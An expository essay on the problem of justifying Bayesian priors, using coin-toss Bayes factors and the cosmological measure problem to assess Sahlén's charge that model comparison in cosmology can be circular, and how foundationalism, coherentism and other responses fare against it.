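# Circular confirmation and the justification of Bayesian priors: foundationalism and coherentism as responses

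## What is a prior, and why does it need a justification?

Bayesian inference is a way of reasoning from data to hypotheses in which probabilities stand for degrees of belief. It starts with a prior, the probability someone assigns to a hypothesis before taking the data into account, and ends with a posterior, the probability they assign afterwards. Bayes' theorem specifies how to get from the prior to the posterior, but not where the prior should come from.

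That gap matters most when scientists compare whole theories and can expect little new data. The cosmologist Sahlén (2018) argued in *On Probability and Cosmology* that claims about the universe as a whole are in this position because there is only one universe to observe. In Sahlén's view, the prior may therefore strongly influence the conclusion, and a theory's apparent support may be circular. Sahlén added that neither foundationalism nor coherentism, the two best-known philosophical theories of what makes a belief justified, appears able to justify the prior. Assessing this argument requires a little probability theory and epistemology (the study of knowledge and justified belief), and a coin toss can introduce both.

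### From prior to posterior

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most Bayesians accept two core rules for credences. One is that credences should obey the axioms of probability: none is negative, the credences in a complete set of exclusive possibilities sum to 1, and the credence in a proposition is the sum of the credences in the possibilities that make it true. The other is conditionalization. When someone learns the data D and nothing else, the new credence in a hypothesis H should equal the old credence in H given D. In practice the person strikes out every possibility that D excludes and scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1 again. Bayes' theorem gives the result:

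$$P(H\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

Here P(H) is the prior and P(H | D) is the posterior. P(D | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if H is true. The denominator is the probability of the data under each hypothesis, averaged over all the hypotheses and weighted by their priors. The theorem itself is uncontroversial and follows from the axioms in a couple of lines.

The word "before" in the definition of a prior refers to logical order, not time. *Bayes in the sky*, a review of Bayesian methods in cosmology (Trotta 2008), points out that a scientist may write down the prior after the data have come in, as long as it reflects what they knew apart from the data.

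MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, distinguishes two levels of inference at which statisticians use Bayes' theorem. At the first level, they assume a model is true and infer the probable values of its parameters, which are its adjustable quantities. This level has a parameter prior, which distributes probability over the possible values of a parameter within the model. At the second level, they infer which of several models is more probable, using a model prior, which is the probability of a whole model relative to its rivals.

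For a parameter θ in a model M, Bayes' theorem reads

$$p(\theta\mid D,M)=\frac{p(D\mid\theta,M)\,p(\theta\mid M)}{p(D\mid M)}$$

The denominator is the same for every value of θ, so anyone who only wants to estimate θ can ignore it. For comparing models it is the quantity that counts. It is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model gives the data, averaged over the parameter prior:

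$$p(D\mid M)=\int p(D\mid\theta,M)\,p(\theta\mid M)\,d\theta$$

Physicists call this number the "Bayesian evidence". The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor, and it converts the odds before the data into the odds after them:

$$\frac{P(M_1\mid D)}{P(M_2\mid D)}=\frac{p(D\mid M_1)}{p(D\mid M_2)}\times\frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)}$$

The posterior odds equal the Bayes factor times the prior odds. A reader who disagrees with the model priors can substitute others without recalculating the Bayes factor. Changing the parameter priors does require recalculating it, because they are inside the integrals used to compute it.

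### Fourteen heads in twenty tosses

Suppose someone tosses a coin 20 times and records the exact sequence, which contains 14 heads and 6 tails. Two rival models could account for the sequence. In the fair-coin model, every toss has probability ½ of heads, and there are no adjustable parameters. In the bias model, every toss has the same unknown probability θ of heads. The parameter prior for θ is uniform, meaning that intervals of equal length between 0 and 1 get equal probability.

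The fair-coin model gives this sequence a probability of (½)²⁰, or about 9.54 × 10⁻⁷. The bias model gives it θ¹⁴(1 − θ)⁶ for each value of θ, and the average over the uniform prior is

$$\int_0^1\theta^{14}(1-\theta)^6\,d\theta=\frac{14!\,6!}{21!}\approx 1.23\times10^{-6}$$

Both numbers are tiny because any particular sequence of 20 tosses is improbable. Recording only the number of heads would make both 38,760 times larger and leave their ratio unchanged. The Bayes factor is about 1.29 in favour of bias. Someone who gives the two models equal priors ends with a posterior probability of 0.56 for bias. Someone who starts at 9 to 1 for a fair coin, reasoning that most coins are close to fair, ends at about 7 to 1. The tosses change neither person's view much, and on Jeffreys' scale, the conventional yardstick for Bayes factors that Trotta reproduces, odds below about 3 to 1 count as inconclusive.

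That may look too cautious, since 70 per cent heads seems lopsided. The value that fits best, θ = 0.7, gives the sequence a probability of 4.94 × 10⁻⁶, more than five times what the fair-coin model gives it. But the uniform prior does not concentrate on 0.7. It also covers values such as 0.1 and 0.3, which make 14 heads in 20 very improbable, and these drag the average down. MacKay expresses the penalty as an "Occam factor":

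$$\text{marginal likelihood}\approx\text{best-fit likelihood}\times\frac{\text{posterior width}}{\text{prior width}}$$

For the coin, the prior width is 1. The posterior width is the range of values that remain plausible after the tosses. One way to measure it is by the width of a rectangle with the same area as the posterior and the same height as its peak, which is about 0.25. Multiplying 4.94 × 10⁻⁶ by the ratio of posterior to prior width gives back 1.23 × 10⁻⁶, and the fivefold advantage shrinks to 1.29. MacKay suggests thinking of a model with a free parameter as a set of exclusive submodels, only one of which remains plausible given the data. On this view, the coin's bias model contains about four submodels.

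The name comes from Occam's razor, the advice to accept the simplest explanation that fits. MacKay argues that a Bayesian can follow this advice without a model prior that favours simple models, because the averaging already penalises flexibility. His example is the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11, which both the rule "add 4" and a cubic formula with fractional coefficients fit perfectly. He lets the whole numbers in both rules range from −50 to 50, and the denominators of the fractions from 1 to 50. On those priors, arithmetic progressions as a class give the sequence a probability of about one in ten thousand and cubic rules give it 2.5 × 10⁻¹², so the Bayes factor is about forty million to one in favour of arithmetic progressions.

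MacKay concedes that this figure depends on subjective assumptions about the parameters, but replies that inference is impossible without assumptions. He adds that some Occam factor penalises the more complex theory whatever the details of the priors. That is fair for the number sequence, where the margin is so large that reasonable changes to the ranges would not change which theory wins. For the coin, the margin is small enough that the details decide the outcome. Suppose two people see the same tosses and both describe their model as "the coin is biased". One expects any bias to favour heads, perhaps because the coin's owner profits from heads, and so spreads the prior evenly between ½ and 1. The Bayes factor for bias rises to 2.48. The other expects a bias towards tails and spreads the prior evenly between 0 and ½. The Bayes factor then drops to 0.10, or about 10 to 1 in favour of the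 fair coin.

Neither of them needs to have seen the result before choosing a prior. Someone who preferred the upper half only after counting 14 heads would have a fitted prior, which is one chosen by looking at the same data it then helps to assess. Fitted priors raise a separate difficulty.

Parameter estimates are usually less sensitive to the prior than Bayes factors are. Replacing the uniform prior with the one that favours heads raises the average value of θ after the tosses only from 0.68 to 0.69, but nearly doubles the Bayes factor. The prior that favours tails does distort the estimate, since it rules out every value above ½. Trotta explains that the choice of prior affects model comparison much more than estimation because the range of the parameter prior sets the size of the penalty on the more complex model.

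### Why a prior needs a reason

A prior can reverse a verdict, so it is natural to ask what justifies it. The axioms of probability don't settle this, because all three priors for the coin satisfy them. Bayesians call satisfying the axioms "probabilistic coherence". The problem of the priors is the question of what else should govern a prior. The *Bayesian Epistemology* entry illustrates it with observers on a field trip who see a hundred ravens, all black. Under the two core rules alone, whether they should now be more confident that the next raven will be black depends on their prior.

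Under some priors, each black ball drawn from a bag lowers the probability that the next will be black. Suppose someone is certain that the bag holds five black balls and five white ones, and draws without replacement. If the first three balls are black, their probability that the next is black should fall from ½ to 2/7. A prior of the same shape about ravens seems perverse, because each black raven would lower the credence that the next is black, but it violates no axiom of probability.

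Subjective Bayesians accept that consequence. They hold that every probabilistically coherent prior is permissible and needs no further defense. On this view, neither the person who finds odds of 10 to 1 for a fair coin nor the person who finds 2.48 to 1 for a biased one can point to a mistake in the other's reasoning. Objective Bayesians require more than coherence, typically a rule that spreads credence evenly unless there is a reason not to, but there are rival accounts of what "evenly" means.

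Earlier data often provide an obvious defence of a prior. As Sahlén notes, the posterior from one Bayesian analysis becomes the prior for the next. After the 20 tosses, a person who began with the uniform prior gives heads on the next toss a probability of 15/22, about 0.68, and can defend that figure by pointing to the tosses. However, the figure also depends on the uniform prior, which was not based on any tosses. One could appeal to experience with other coins, but learning about this coin from others requires a prior about how similar coins are to each other.

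The problem of the priors leads to a much older problem, the regress of reasons, which the philosopher Klein describes in *Infinitism*. Someone gives a reason, r₁, for a belief. Asked for a reason for r₁, the person gives r₂, and then r₃ for r₂. If this goes on indefinitely, there is always another reason to give, and nothing seems to have been gained. If a reason is repeated, the argument is circular. If the person runs out of reasons, the stopping point looks arbitrary. Klein finds the regress in Aristotle, who thought that reasoning must have starting points for which no reason can be given, and in Sextus Empiricus, the ancient sceptic who concluded that one should suspend judgement.

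The regress depends on the principle that a belief cannot get justification from something that lacks it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives the example of predicting that a man called Fred will die soon. If the only ground for the prediction is that Fred has an untreatable cancer, and the only ground for believing he has the cancer is a hunch, then the prediction is no more justified than the hunch. Similarly, a Bayes factor that rests on a prior cannot get justification from that prior if the prior has none.

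The entry pairs this with a more demanding principle, which says that a person must also be justified in believing that the evidence makes the conclusion probable. Many philosophers reject it because they think it confuses having a justified belief with being able to show that one has it. A Bayesian will find it harder to reject, because the parameter prior helps determine how strongly 14 heads support the claim that the coin is biased. If the prior is unsupported, so is the link between evidence and conclusion, even when nobody doubts the tosses.

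In the coin example, a critic might first ask why the prior should be spread evenly over θ. The defender answers that nothing favours one value over another. The critic can then ask why an absence of reasons calls for equal probabilities over θ rather than over the odds θ/(1 − θ), which would give a different prior. The defender can now appeal to a further principle, fall back on the claim that spreading evenly over θ is natural, or decline to answer.

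There are three well-known ways to resist the sceptical conclusion. Foundationalism holds that all justification ultimately rests on basic beliefs, which are justified without support from other beliefs. Coherentism holds that beliefs are justified by how well they support one another in a system. Infinitism holds that the chain of reasons neither ends nor repeats, and that beliefs can still gain justification from it. It is the least popular of the three by a clear margin, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology*.

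Coherentists use "coherence" to mean mutual support among beliefs, which requires much more than probabilistic coherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives the example of three beliefs about a suspect called John: that he was at the scene of a robbery, that he owns the type of gun the robber used, and that he paid a large sum into his bank account the next day. Each belief makes the others more probable. Probabilistic coherence doesn't require this support, since a person could obey every axiom of probability while holding unrelated beliefs.

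Philosophers devised all three theories for beliefs, but a prior is a distribution of credence. To apply the theories to a prior, one has to treat a claim such as "this is a reasonable way to spread credence over θ" as the belief that needs justifying. That belief is about how to reason, not about the coin, so whatever justifies beliefs about coins may not justify it.

### Confirmation and explanation

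Evidence confirms a hypothesis, in the Bayesian sense, when it ought to raise one's credence in that hypothesis. A hypothesis explains the evidence when it gives the reason the evidence came about. Evidence often confirms a hypothesis that explains it, but it can also confirm one that does not. A falling barometer confirms that a storm is coming, but the storm does not explain the reading, because low pressure causes both.

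In model comparison too, a theory can explain an observation well without the observation favoring it over a rival. Trotta recalls that irregularities in the motion of Uranus led Leverrier and Adams, using Newton's theory of gravity, to predict a further planet, and that observers found Neptune within one degree of the predicted position in 1846. The discovery strongly confirmed Newton's theory against one that predicted no such planet, but not against Einstein's theory of gravity, which for this purpose makes the same prediction, so that the Bayes factor between the two is 1. The explanation of Uranus's motion, that Neptune pulls on it, is equally good in both comparisons.

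Sahlén says that the two levels of inference, parameter estimation and model comparison, correspond to description and explanation. This link has some support in philosophy. How well a theory explains evidence seems closely related to how well the evidence confirms it, and some Bayesians define explanatory power in terms of changes in credence. But a marginal likelihood measures only how probable a model made the data, given its parameter prior. The coin may have landed heads 14 times because one face is heavier, or because the person tossing it has learned to control the toss. The bias model includes neither cause, so even a Bayes factor of a thousand in its favour would not identify which one was responsible.

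## What is the charge of circular confirmation?

The charge applies to a narrow class of cases. Sahlén accepts that data usually accumulate until the initial prior stops mattering, so he restricts the argument to properties of the universe as a whole that further observation cannot determine much more precisely. The charge does not apply to the coin, because anyone who doubts the prior can toss it again. It may apply to the initial conditions of the universe, because astronomers see only a finite region from a single place.

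### The measure problem

Sahlén's main example is inflation, the hypothesis that the early universe went through a brief phase of exponential expansion. Smeenk (2013), in *Predictability Crisis in Early Universe Cosmology*, explains that inflation was originally appealing because it made the flatness and uniformity of the observed universe unsurprising. Without inflation, the universe seems to have needed a very special initial state. But inflation needs suitable initial conditions too, and if those are even rarer, it has only replaced one unlikely beginning with another. Judging whether they are rarer requires assigning probabilities to different initial conditions. Cosmologists call a rule for doing so a measure, and the measure problem is the question of which measure to use and why. A measure over initial conditions plays the same role as a parameter prior.

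The main technical obstacle is infinity. Smeenk illustrates it by asking for the probability that a randomly picked positive integer is even. If the integers are listed as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the share of even numbers approaches ½. But if they are listed as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, the share approaches ⅓. Both lists include every positive integer exactly once, and nothing about the integers makes either order the correct one.

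The probability of inflation is ambiguous in the same way. General relativity supplies a natural-looking measure on the simplest model universes, but Schiffrin and Wald (2012) point out in *Measure and Probability in Cosmology* that its total is infinite. A set of universes then has probability 0 if its measure is finite and 1 if the measure of everything outside it is finite. If both are infinite, it has no definite probability. To get a number, cosmologists exclude universes above a certain size, work out what fraction of the rest inflate, and let the size limit grow.

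The answer depends on when they apply the limit. Smeenk reports that Carroll and Tam applied it before inflation and found a probability near one for 60 e-folds of expansion (an e-fold is growth by a factor of about 2.72). Gibbons and Turok applied it afterwards and found about 10⁻⁸⁰. The results differ so much because a universe that meets the limit after inflating must have started out tiny, and the measure gives very little weight to universes that start out tiny. Gibbons and Turok (2008), in *The Measure Problem in Cosmology*, put the probability of N e-folds at roughly e to the power −3N, which is about 10⁻⁷⁸ for 60 e-folds.

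A second version of the problem comes from eternal inflation. In many models the expansion stops in some regions, which become "pocket universes", but continues between them forever. This produces infinitely many pockets with different properties, so cosmologists need a measure to say what an observer should expect to see. *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026) still counts this among inflation's open challenges, although according to *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) most approaches lead to similar conclusions.

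### The argument in steps

Sahlén does not number his premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Bayesians compare models by their marginal likelihoods, which depend on the parameter priors.
2. When the parameters describe the whole universe, their probable values may depend on the laws of nature, or on other global properties that nobody has identified. Only one combination of laws and parameters is open to observation, so no data can reveal the dependence.
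3. Some correction to the prior is therefore always permissible. No observation constrains it, and it can rescale the marginal likelihood by any non-negative amount.
4. Scientists normally calibrate probabilities by comparing them with repeated outcomes. With one universe they cannot, and they risk calibrating the probabilities to their own assumptions.
5. Cosmologists count a measure as explanatory when it gives the observed universe a probability that they have set as a target. They may want what we observe to be highly probable, or average, or certain to occur somewhere.
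6. When a measure reaches the target, its success may only reflect the assumptions behind it. Bayesian comparison of such models is thus "non-explanatory, and at best only self-confirmatory".

The first premise is uncontroversial. In the coin example, changing only the parameter prior lowered the Bayes factor from 2.48 to 0.10. The other steps are more doubtful.

### How much can an unknown dependence change?

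Sahlén writes the correction to the prior Π as δΠ, so that the marginal likelihood becomes

$$\int p(D\mid\theta,M)\,\bigl[\Pi(\theta)+\delta\Pi(\theta)\bigr]\,d\theta$$

The corrected prior remains a probability distribution only if δΠ integrates to zero and never makes the prior negative. The marginal likelihood is then still an average of likelihoods, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. For the coin, the best-fitting bias makes the sequence 5.18 times as probable as the fair-coin model does, so no correction to the prior can raise the Bayes factor for bias above 5.18. If only a tenth of the prior probability can be corrected, the Bayes factor stays between 1.16 and 1.68.

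So "any non-negative amount" is too strong as long as the likelihood stays fixed. Sahlén also allows the laws themselves to vary, which would change the likelihood and move the ceiling. But a change of laws that alters the probability of the data amounts to a different model, and if someone can write that model down, it can enter the comparison separately. The weakened step is still troubling, because nobody knows how large the correction might be, and it could be large without reaching the ceiling.

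A Bayesian has an obvious reply, which is to average over the unknown dependence as over any other unknown. Let s label the possible dependences and let h(s) be the credence in each. Then

$$p(D\mid M)=\int p(D\mid M,s)\,h(s)\,ds$$

This gives a single, well-defined number. Suppose that the direction of a biased coin's bias depends on an unknown fact about how the mint works. If the mint works one way, the bias is towards heads and the Bayes factor is 2.48. If it works the other way, the bias is towards tails and the Bayes factor is 0.10. Someone with a credence of 0.8 in the first possibility gets an overall Bayes factor of 2.0, which favours bias. Someone with a credence of 0.2 in it gets 0.58, which favours the fair coin.

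The averaging moves the problem up a level, since both people must now justify their weights. But whatever weights they choose, the answer stays between 0.10 and 2.48, and if every candidate dependence had favoured the same model, the weights would not have affected which model won. Sahlén's step is therefore damaging only where plausible dependences lead to opposite verdicts. His argument shows that this could happen in cosmology, but not that it always does.

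Khoury and Wong (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning in Eternal Inflation*, tried something similar with measures themselves, treating two families of measures as rival hypotheses about when our pocket universe formed. The uniform-time hypothesis spreads probability evenly over the time since eternal inflation began. The late-time hypothesis weights each moment by the volume of space, which concentrates nearly all the probability at very late times. They computed the marginal likelihood of each and found that the data overwhelmingly favour uniform time, given some general assumptions about how often one kind of region turns into another.

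This is evidence that data can sometimes bear on a measure. But Khoury and Wong also assumed comparable prior odds for the two hypotheses, and they spread credence evenly over the possible initial states, reasoning that nothing favours one over another. They report that the choice of initial state makes little difference. The Bayes factor is also so lopsided that the prior odds don't need to be exactly even. A critic can still ask why these two hypotheses were the ones to compare, or why ignorance calls for spreading credence evenly.

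### Does the dependence break the probability axioms?

Sahlén also concludes that the unknown dependence generally violates additivity, the rule for summing the probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities. Cosmologists would then be working with "quasi-probabilities". His conclusion looks mistaken, because additivity is compatible with any pattern of dependence.

Suppose the laws of nature are either standard or modified, and some constant is either high or low. One person treats the two questions as independent and gives each of the four combinations a credence of 0.25. Another thinks they are linked, and gives 0.4 each to standard-high and modified-low and 0.1 each to the other two. Both sets of credences sum to 1, and both give a high constant a credence of 0.5. If the link is real, the first person's credences are inaccurate but still coherent. Someone would violate the additivity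 axiom by mixing the two sets, for example by giving 0.4 to standard-high and 0.25 to modified-high while still giving 0.5 to a high constant.

He also observes, correctly, that one derivation of the probability rules, Cox's theorem, does not require additivity over infinitely many possibilities. But it does require additivity over finitely many, which is all the example above needs. The measure problem is hardest to reconcile with the axioms in the infinite case, because infinitely many pocket universes, like the integers, cannot be given equal positive probabilities that sum to 1. Cosmologists avoid this by choosing an order or a cutoff. Guth, Kaiser and Nomura (2013), in *Inflationary Paradigm after Planck 2013*, stress that the measures proposed so far obey all the standard rules of probability.

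Sahlén also suggests that another axiom fails, the one that requires the sample space to include every possible outcome, because with only one observable universe, nobody can check the sample space against repeated outcomes. A Bayesian can complete it by reserving some credence for "none of the above", but cannot calculate how probable the data would be if that option were true. Nobody can therefore say how probable a theory is in absolute terms, but a Bayesian can still compare two stated theories because, as Smeenk notes, the unstated alternatives cancel out of their odds.

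The charge of circularity can hold without the claim about the axioms if many coherent priors are available and the data cannot determine which one to adopt.

### One universe, and nothing to calibrate against

*Cosmic Confusions* (Norton 2010) gives an example of how this can happen. A cosmic parameter can take any of the values k₁, k₂, k₃ and so on, and nobody has any idea which is correct. A subjective Bayesian must still choose a prior, and happens to give k₁₃₅ a probability of 0.00095 and k₁₃₆ a probability of 0.00005. Evidence eventually rules out every value except those two, and conditionalization then gives k₁₃₅ a probability of 0.95. The Bayesian is now nearly certain of k₁₃₅, but the preference for it over k₁₃₆ comes entirely from the arbitrary choice of prior.

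In Norton's example, a great deal of evidence did not correct the 19 to 1 ratio because the two surviving values gave every piece of it the same probability. The danger Sahlén describes therefore depends less on the amount of data than on whether any obtainable data would be more probable under one hypothesis than under the other. Having only one universe makes a lack of such data more likely, but it can occur in other cases too.

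We can also calibrate a probability without repetition. If a coin will be tossed once and then melted down, we can still give the outcome a sensible probability by relying on what we know about coins and tossing. In cosmology, the corresponding knowledge would be about a physical process that produces universes, and here Sahlén's case is stronger. Norton compares a collection of possible universes to a deck of cards. Someone must shuffle and deal the 52 cards before the ace of hearts has a probability of 1/52.

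Schiffrin and Wald make a similar point about the measure from general relativity. Physicists successfully use the same kind of measure for gases, but they can usually argue that a gas has had time to reach equilibrium. The universe has not had that time on the largest scales. Smeenk concludes that linking this measure to probability is a bare assumption, about as well supported as a Creator who picks an initial state by throwing darts.

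A single universe can still refute a measure. The simplest measure for eternal inflation, the proper-time cutoff, counts the pocket universes that have formed by a given time and then lets that time grow. The fastest-growing regions may expand by an e-fold every 10⁻³⁷ seconds or so, and the number of new pockets grows with them, so almost all the pockets in the count are extremely young. Guth and colleagues calculate that a pocket 14 billion years old, like ours, is suppressed by a factor of around 10 to the power −10⁵⁵, and they consider the measure ruled out by observation. If probabilities in cosmology were calibrated only to themselves, no measure could fail this badly. Sahlén allows some hope of falsifying extreme measures. His claim is better read as applying to the measures that pass such tests.

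### Choosing a measure that fits

What cosmologists do after a measure fails is disputed. Ijjas, Steinhardt and Loeb (2014), in *Inflationary schism after Planck2013*, argue that weighting by volume was the natural measure for inflation, and that its failure should have counted against the theory. Instead, they say, defenders of inflation dropped the measure and looked for one that would agree with observation. On this view, no observation can refute the theory, because a failed prediction only leads to another change of measure. This is very close to Sahlén's charge, but it is made against named physicists.

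Guth and colleagues had already given part of an answer. They say they did not choose a measure using data from the Planck satellite, which mapped the radiation left over from the early universe. They also argue that the main predictions of inflation, such as the flatness of space, depend only on its final phase and hold whatever came before. But they say they would treat the success or failure of predictions about the earliest conditions as part of exploring the measure problem, not as a test of inflation, and so they concede what Ijjas and colleagues allege about those predictions.

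The defence works better for the other predictions, though Smeenk doubts that it can avoid the need for a measure. If inflation is eternal, flatness and the other predicted features hold only in some pockets, and we need a measure to say that we should expect to be in one of them. He argues that cosmologists therefore end up testing a theory and a measure together. If they are free to pick the measure, they can rescue almost any theory by "jerrymandering".

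One way to limit that freedom is to make the measure part of the theory. Page (2014), in *Cosmological Ontology and Epistemology*, proposes that the likelihood of a complete theory of the universe should be the normalized measure it gives to our observation. If a theory leaves the measure open, its prior must then be divided among the candidate measures. With a hundred equally weighted candidates, only one of which makes the data probable, the theory as a whole gets about a hundredth of the support it would have had if it had specified that measure from the start. The confirmation is circular only when someone looks at the data, picks the successful measure and gives it all the weight. Page's proposal does not justify the priors of the complete theories, and he discusses whether there is a better guide to them than mathematical simplicity.

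In at least one case, the order of events also rules out this kind of circularity. The cosmological constant is an energy of empty space that speeds up cosmic expansion, and estimates of it from quantum theory are about 120 orders of magnitude too large. In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg reasoned that if the constant varies across a multiverse, observers will find themselves only where it is small enough for galaxies to form. He treated all values within that range as equally probable. Most physicists then assumed that the constant was zero, but Weinberg predicted a nonzero value, which was within two orders of magnitude of the one that astronomers inferred about a decade later. According to Smeenk, refined versions of the calculation give the observed value a probability of 5 or 12 per cent.

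Weinberg's prior was an assumption, but he did not choose it to match the measurement, and the measurement could have contradicted his prediction. Smeenk still thinks that the prediction's success shows little. Weinberg listed four different multiverse proposals that would have served equally well, so the prediction could not favour any of them. That is a good objection, but a different one from circularity. Smeenk argues more broadly that even with a unique, well-motivated measure, cosmologists would still need to justify the assumption that we are typical observers, and say what we are typical of. Predictions of this kind would then show only that a multiverse is compatible with what we see.

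### The verdict and the three responses

Sahlén argues against foundationalism and coherentism in only a few sentences. He says that the risk of circular confirmation echoes the common objections that foundationalism can become arbitrary and that coherentism can support almost anything.

For example, a foundationalist choosing a measure might hold that pocket universes should count in proportion to their volume, but have no answer when asked why. A coherentist might argue that a certain measure makes our universe typical if inflation is true, that inflation accounts for the data, and that the data agree with the measure. A rival could give an equally coherent argument for another measure. But Sahlén does not discuss any particular version of either theory or consider how its defenders would reply. Foundations can be arbitrary, but it does not follow that all of them are, and the same is true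 of coherence. His verdict challenges both theories, but he has not shown that they cannot meet the challenge.

He sees three consistent responses to the ambiguity:

- Declare model comparison meaningless in these cases and stay silent.
- Add explanatory principles that restrict the prior, such as an anthropic principle or a preference for elegant theories.
- Bring in new domains of evidence, such as the mathematical structure of accepted theories.

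Sahlén favours combining the last two in a generalised form of the Bayesian evidence, and suggests that foundherentism, a blend of foundationalism and coherentism, might suit it. The obvious objection is that a principle used to restrict the prior needs justifying as much as the prior did. He more or less grants this, saying that nobody can prove the new valuations correct, that they are of the same basic kind as ordinary priors, and that his framework does not remove the ambiguity. Its advantage is that scientists would have to state openly the preferences they already rely on, but this does not answer the charge of circularity.

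He accepts that silence is a respectable position, provided that those who adopt it also stop making Bayesian claims about the measure problem. Hollands and Wald (2002) take a similar position in *Comment on Inflation and Alternative Cosmology*. They think nobody can reliably estimate the probability of inflation without some understanding of the physical processes that set the initial state, so better physics could end their silence.

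Norton, whose proposal is not among the three, argues that Bayesians go wrong when they use a low probability to express a lack of evidence. If nothing is known about a constant, a spread-out prior gives a low probability to any narrow range of values, and so a high probability to the claim that the constant lies outside it. That high probability expresses strong support for a definite claim, although it comes only from ignorance. Norton would say instead that the evidence gives the same neutral degree of support to every claim it leaves open, including claims that combine many possibilities. An additive measure over universes cannot represent this kind of support. In his example of the two surviving values, k₁₃₅ and k₁₃₆ would be equally supported, and the spurious 95 per cent would disappear.

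This prevents self-confirmation, but it has a serious drawback. When the background evidence is completely neutral and both models entail the data, Norton's rule gives no reason to prefer either. Norton also admits that nobody has a complete logic covering both neutral and unfavourable evidence, so a cosmologist who gave up probabilities would not yet have a full replacement for them.

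## When does fitting a prior to the data count the data twice?

The uniform prior for the coin, chosen without looking at the tosses, gave a Bayes factor of 1.29 in favour of bias. Suppose someone instead counts the 14 heads in 20 tosses and only then declares that the coin, if biased, lands heads with a probability of exactly 0.7. This puts all the prior probability under the bias hypothesis on the value that fits best, so the same tosses now give a Bayes factor of 5.18, the highest value any prior could give.

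A subtler way to fit a prior is to start from the uniform one, work out the posterior, and then use that posterior as the prior for the same 20 tosses. The posterior is proportional to the likelihood, so the likelihood enters the average twice:

$$\frac{\int_0^1\theta^{28}(1-\theta)^{12}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1\theta^{14}(1-\theta)^{6}\,d\theta}\approx 3.55\times10^{-6}$$

Dividing by the fair coin's likelihood of 9.54 × 10⁻⁷ gives a Bayes factor of 3.73. Repeating the step with the new posterior as the prior gives 4.26. Further rounds concentrate the prior around 0.7 and raise the Bayes factor towards 5.18.

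A more extreme model assigns a probability of 1 to this exact sequence of heads and tails. The fair-coin model assigns it a probability of 1 in 1,048,576, so the Bayes factor is 1,048,576 in favor of the extreme model. Nobody would take this as proof that the sequence was predetermined, but the extreme model satisfies every axiom of probability and fits the data perfectly.

Fitting also makes it impossible for the tosses to count against bias. Let L(θ) be the probability of the observed sequence when the chance of heads is θ, and let θ* be the value that makes it largest. The bias model allows every value from 0 to 1, including ½, so

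$$L(\theta^*)=\max_\theta L(\theta)\;\ge\;L(\tfrac12)$$

The best-fitted prior puts all its probability on θ*, so its Bayes factor against the fair coin is L(θ*)/L(½), which is never below 1 and equals 1 only when exactly half the tosses are heads. The same proof works whenever one model is a special case of the other. But with the uniform prior, any number of heads from 7 to 13 favours the fair coin, and a fair coin gives a number in that range about 88 per cent of the time. If the coin is fair, the uniform prior will therefore probably yield evidence of that, which a prior fitted to the data can never do.

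### Spreading the weight in advance

A Bayesian can answer this without banning anyone from looking at the data. The hypothesis that the coin has a 0.7 chance of heads is legitimate, but it was a mistake to give it all the prior probability when nothing before the tosses distinguished it from 0.2 or 0.55. We can instead divide the range from 0 to 1 into a hundred equal slots and give the midpoint of each a prior probability of one hundredth. The midpoints 0.695 and 0.705 each have a Bayes factor of about 5.18 against the fair coin, but the average over all hundred is again 1.29.

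The same reasoning applies to the hypothesis that the sequence was predetermined. There are 1,048,576 possible sequences, and for each there is a model on which that sequence was bound to occur. Suppose someone gives predetermination in general a prior of one in a thousand, with no view about which sequence it would be. Each model then gets a prior of about one in a billion. The tosses rule out all but one of these models and multiply the remaining model's odds against the fair coin by 1,048,576, to about one in a thousand. The person has learned which sequence was predetermined, if any was, but has gained no reason to believe in predetermination.

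This reply assumes that the person can list the candidates and say what weights they should have had before the tosses. Equal weights are a choice too, and someone who had put all the weight on the upper half of the range would get 2.48 instead of 1.29. The accounting removes only the extra support that came from choosing after seeing the tosses, and it does not determine which of the two people was right.

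It also assumes that everyone knows which candidates were considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. With so many pairs, some high correlations were likely to arise by chance, and a reader who hears only about the strongest one cannot discount it properly. Sahlén objects that in cosmology the prior may depend on facts nobody has identified, in which case nobody can give a full list of candidates. Page's proposal to divide a theory's prior among its candidate measures applies the same kind of discount, and it works only as far as cosmologists can identify those measures.

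### Priors learned from other data

Using data to choose a prior is harmless when different data assess it. Suppose that each half of the coin sequence contained seven heads. Under the uniform prior, the first ten tosses give a Bayes factor of 0.78, slightly against bias. The posterior after those tosses then serves as the prior for the next ten, which give 1.66 in favour of bias. Multiplying the two figures gives 1.29, the same as analysing all 20 tosses at once. This has to happen, because

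$$p(D_1,D_2\mid M)=p(D_1\mid M)\,p(D_2\mid D_1,M)$$

The first ten tosses helped shape the prior for the later ones, but no toss was evidence for a prior it had helped shape.

Someone could also report only the 1.66, using the first half of the data to build the prior and the second half as a test. This loses some information but counts nothing twice. Cross-validation extends the idea by splitting the data in many ways, each time fitting a model to one part and scoring it on the rest. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science*, argue that this method preserves part of the common intuition against double-counting, although ordinary hypothesis tests do not.

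One can also learn a prior for this coin from other coins. Suppose someone has tossed many coins from the same mint and found that their probabilities of heads cluster around ½, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. A bell-shaped prior with that centre and spread (a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 50) is highly informative, but all of its information comes from the other coins. It gives a Bayes factor of 1.19 for bias and lowers the estimate for this coin from 0.68 to 0.53.

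Empirical Bayes is a common way to do this. The statistician picks a family of priors and chooses the member that makes the whole collection of data most probable. If the collection includes a thousand coins, the coin under study has little influence on the choice, and the double use is slight. If it includes only this coin, the best-fitting member is a spike at 0.7 and the Bayes factor is again 5.18. *The Lindley paradox* (2016) warns that empirical Bayes can overfit in this way, fitting accidents of the data set as well as real patterns. The paper says that using data twice requires careful justification, but does not rule it out.

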